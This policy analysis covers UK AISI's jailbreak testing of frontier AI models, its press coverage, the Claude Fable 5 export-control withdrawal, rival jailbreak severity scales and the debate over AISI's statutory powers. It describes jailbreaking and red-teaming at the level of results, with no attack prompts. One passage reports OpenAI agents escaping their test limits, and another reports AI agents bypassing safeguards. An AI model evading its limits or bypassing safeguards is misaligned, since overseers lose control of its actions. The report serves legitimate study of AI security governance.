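AISI has not published a result for Astra's safeguards. Private testers failed to break Astra, but this is weaker evidence than a failure by AISI would be, because private testers do not always find what AISI finds. Two of the companies that tested Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8, 10a Labs and ALICE, completed none of their assigned tasks. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task, while AISI needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions.

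## How the findings were reported and used by policymakers

Most people learned of AISI's results from news stories and government statements rather than from AISI's own reports. In 2024 these accounts focused on how easily safeguards broke, and in 2025 on how much safeguards had improved.

### From "highly vulnerable" to "huge strides"

AISI published its first results for a group of models on 20 May 2024, the day before Britain and South Korea opened an AI summit in Seoul. In a progress report the same day, AISI mentioned the jailbreaks in one sentence, alongside news of a San Francisco office, a partnership with Canada and free software for testing models.

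Reporters focused on the jailbreaks. Villegas (2024) built *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds*, a story in the Scottish magazine Holyrood, around AISI's own phrase "highly vulnerable". Villegas gave no compliance rates and wrote that AISI had tested five models, although the safeguard results covered four. The story also reported near the top that models produced harmful content even without an attack. AISI had written that "some" did, and most of the models refused most harmful questions when asked plainly.

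Infosecurity Magazine ran an equally stark headline but included more of the data, including the correct number of models and the comparison with plain requests. It reported harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated an attack "five times in a row", which could easily be misread to mean that the attack hardly ever failed. AISI had counted a question as a success for the attack if any one of the five answers complied.

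Both articles also reported that the models did badly at university-level hacking problems, and Infosecurity Magazine concluded that they were probably little help to attackers. These limits matter because jailbreaking a model gives an attacker only the abilities the model already has. This part of the coverage also went out of date fastest, as two years later Claude Mythos 5 could carry out a simulated attack on a whole company network.

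*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's press release for the December 2025 report, emphasised progress, saying that safeguards were improving and that "huge strides are being made". It acknowledged that every system remained open to "some form of bypass" and that protection varied between companies. But it used the term "universal jailbreak" only to report that the time needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours. It did not mention that AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, which is a much stronger claim than that every system was open to some form of bypass.

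The government also described the fortyfold rise as a change "between model generations". AISI had compared only two models, and only on biological misuse, so its data do not show that a whole generation improved by that factor.

The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but quoting that finding without saying how long the attacks took is misleading because it hides how much the systems differed.

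### How much time imperfect safeguards buy

The government stressed that AISI's report was not meant to make policy recommendations. But AISI argues that safeguards are still worth having, even though they always break, because of the "adaptation buffer", the delay before a dangerous ability spreads from a few guarded systems to cheap or open-weight ones. Governments can use that delay to fix vulnerable software or prepare for an outbreak.

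Let *L* be the time until an open-weight model catches up with the closed model, and *S* the time until a particular attacker has a working jailbreak for the closed model. The buffer against that attacker lasts for the shorter of the two, min(*S*, *L*).

AISI has measured *L* for hacking. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Even a closed model that nobody ever jailbroke would therefore now delay attackers by only about half a year in this field. A developer can give defenders more time by releasing the model to vetted users before the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. AISI's figures are for cyber abilities, and the gap in biology may be longer or shorter.

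*S* varies from one attacker to the next, and AISI's attack times are not estimates of it. Few people could do the work that took AISI's specialists seven hours, and those who could would also have to avoid having their accounts closed. For a hostile state with a team as good as AISI's, *S* may be a matter of days. For a novice who has to wait for someone to leak a jailbreak, it may well be longer than *L*. The buffer therefore suits biology, where the main worry is that a model will help someone without training, better than cyberattacks, where skilled criminal and state groups already exist.

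The delay is useful only if defenders use it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He did not say which models the attackers had used, so it is unclear whether they had jailbroken closed models or run open ones. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It also promises a law that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Parliament had not yet passed it, and a bill can easily take longer than five and a half months to become law and come into force.

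### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak led a government to restrict a model under export-control law for the first time. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the events in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Within days of Fable 5's release on 9 June, American officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. AISI had found its own jailbreak before the launch, but the reports that reached the officials came from the companies.

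Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. Read literally, the ban included AISI's British testers. Anthropic responded by cutting off all public access, presumably because it could not sort customers by nationality.

Anthropic and the administration described the jailbreak differently. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that it had received only "verbal evidence". The administration stressed that its source was a "highly credible trusted partner". When CNAS published on 26 June, the model was still offline and outsiders could not tell who was right.

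Anthropic later restored Fable 5 to users worldwide and invited security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks through the bounty platform HackerOne. It also explained that its classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are harmless or nearly so, and that it had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifiers may therefore block a defender's request to scan an organisation's public-facing systems for weak points.

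Anthropic's defence relied heavily on the word "non-universal", but AISI's findings show why that could not settle the matter. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system in its December 2025 report, so if universality alone justified withdrawing a model, governments would have had to withdraw them all. A narrow jailbreak that lets users reliably find unknown flaws in one widely used program could also do more damage than a broader one that unlocks a hundred answers already in textbooks.

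The parties also define "universal" differently. CNAS requires a jailbreak to succeed on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, which matches neither AISI's loose definition nor Anthropic's strict one. Two parties could therefore disagree about whether a jailbreak is universal without either being dishonest.

### Two scales for severity

CNAS and Anthropic each proposed judging a jailbreak on four axes, only one of which is universality.

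| What the axis measures | CNAS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Range of requests | Universality: one prompt, many in a field, or several fields | Breadth: number of cyber targets, tasks or attack types |
| Danger of the output | Unlocks | Capability gain beyond the attacker's existing tools |
| Access to the method | Diffusion | Discoverability |
| Length of task | Depth: one answer, a conversation, or long agent work | No separate axis |
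| Effort to turn the method into an attack | No separate axis | Ease of weaponisation |

Anthropic's draft covers only cyber jailbreaks. It adds up the scores for each axis and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however many tasks it unlocks. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level set by the total but not lower it. They can raise it for a single very dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even when the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. On Anthropic's scale, therefore, the description "narrow, non-universal" would not have been enough to justify rating the June jailbreak as minor.

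CNAS focuses on who should decide and does not propose a scoring formula. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity and match the response to the risk. Responses would range from a patch to identity checks on users to shutting off public access. Anthropic does not say who decides when a company and a government score the same jailbreak differently, which is what went wrong in June. A company whose product has just gone offline also has an interest in how the scoring works, though the rule against lowering a score limits what it could gain.

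Anthropic measures a jailbreak's capability gain against what attackers can already get elsewhere. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. In December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that led a model to it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This measure is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw a model, but as open-weight models catch up, a jailbreak's score falls even though the safeguard is no stronger and the dangerous ability is more widespread.

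AISI's published results mostly concern breadth and would not be enough to place a system on either scale. The attack times give some indication of how hard a jailbreak is to discover, but Anthropic gives a discoverability score of zero to any method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, as AISI does. Neither the pooled results nor the attack times show how much more the answers would help an attacker than existing tools do.

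CNAS nevertheless relied on AISI's work to judge whether attackers or defenders were ahead. It said defenders were ahead in January 2026, when Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. According to CNAS, AISI's automated technique then brought "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery" in February, and GPT-5.5 was jailbroken in six hours. The UK government had presented a similar figure, "several hours", as evidence of huge progress. The two figures concern different kinds of misuse, so they do not show that jailbreaks had become easier to find. Trajectory Labs' failure to find a universal jailbreak with the February technique is also evidence against CNAS's view.

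### The British argument over AISI's powers

In June the United States had the power to restrict a model but no settled way to judge the jailbreak. In Britain, AISI's experts had broken through Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the institute had no power to restrict the model and could only tell Anthropic.

MPs had worried about AISI's dependence on goodwill since 2024, when Computer Weekly reported the Commons science committee's concern that AISI could not get some models before release. The government later agreed that AI needed its own legislation. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, it promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to put AISI on a statutory footing. But in April 2026, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government preferred to regulate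 nearly all AI according to where people use it, and described AISI's role as building an evidence base.

The question revived in the autumn, mostly for reasons other than jailbreaks. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the science committee to the AI minister on 4 September, began with OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July. Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The White House then asked companies to hold new models back from AISI. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", wording that did not commit it to any of them.

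In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that it hoped to agree with developers on good practice that might later become formal standards, and that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". The paper's introduction does not cite the jailbreak findings and emphasises risks that arise while companies are still developing a model.

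The next day Byrne's committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from four AI companies, and finally from AISI and government officials. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), came out on 18 November and identified ten gaps in British law and policy. These include having no statutory power to obtain models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to stop a release. The report's summary does not cite AISI's jailbreak findings. It mentions bypassed safeguards, but as something AI agents had done rather than something users had got models to do.

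The letter de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham on 29 November moved the debate further from jailbreaks. The next day, Burnham read MPs two passages from it, one about AI companies using AI to build their next models and the other about the possibility that AI's abilities would grow faster than people's ability to control it. Neither passage mentions jailbreaks, nor does the announcement from the Prime Minister's Office. Two of the four principles Burnham set out are relevant to jailbreaks: independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. He offered companies AISI's help with evaluation but did not announce a power to require it.

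Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to the jailbreak tests. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI unprotected models, internal policies and classifier scores, and they fixed the weaknesses it found. A law could compel a company to hand over a model, but compelling such daily cooperation would be difficult. The committee itself credits voluntary cooperation with enabling AISI's "invaluable work", and notes that most developers of the leading models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British access law might not have prevented the 17-day interruption, because the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

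Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI highly effective but think it should rely less on access to models before release. They want it to help build a British industry of private testers and to do more research, for example on how to verify and trace what AI agents do. They add that any shift away from pre-release tests would free staff for this work. Such a shift would weaken jailbreak testing, at least for now, because AISI has broken safeguards that private testers failed to break.

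The committee's case is strongest on what happens after AISI finds a jailbreak. With GPT-5.5, a configuration fault kept AISI from checking whether OpenAI's final safeguards worked, and AISI had no power to delay the release until it could. A power to stop releases would have let the government insist on that check. Ministers would need a rule for when to use that power, and the first gap the committee identifies is that Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable.
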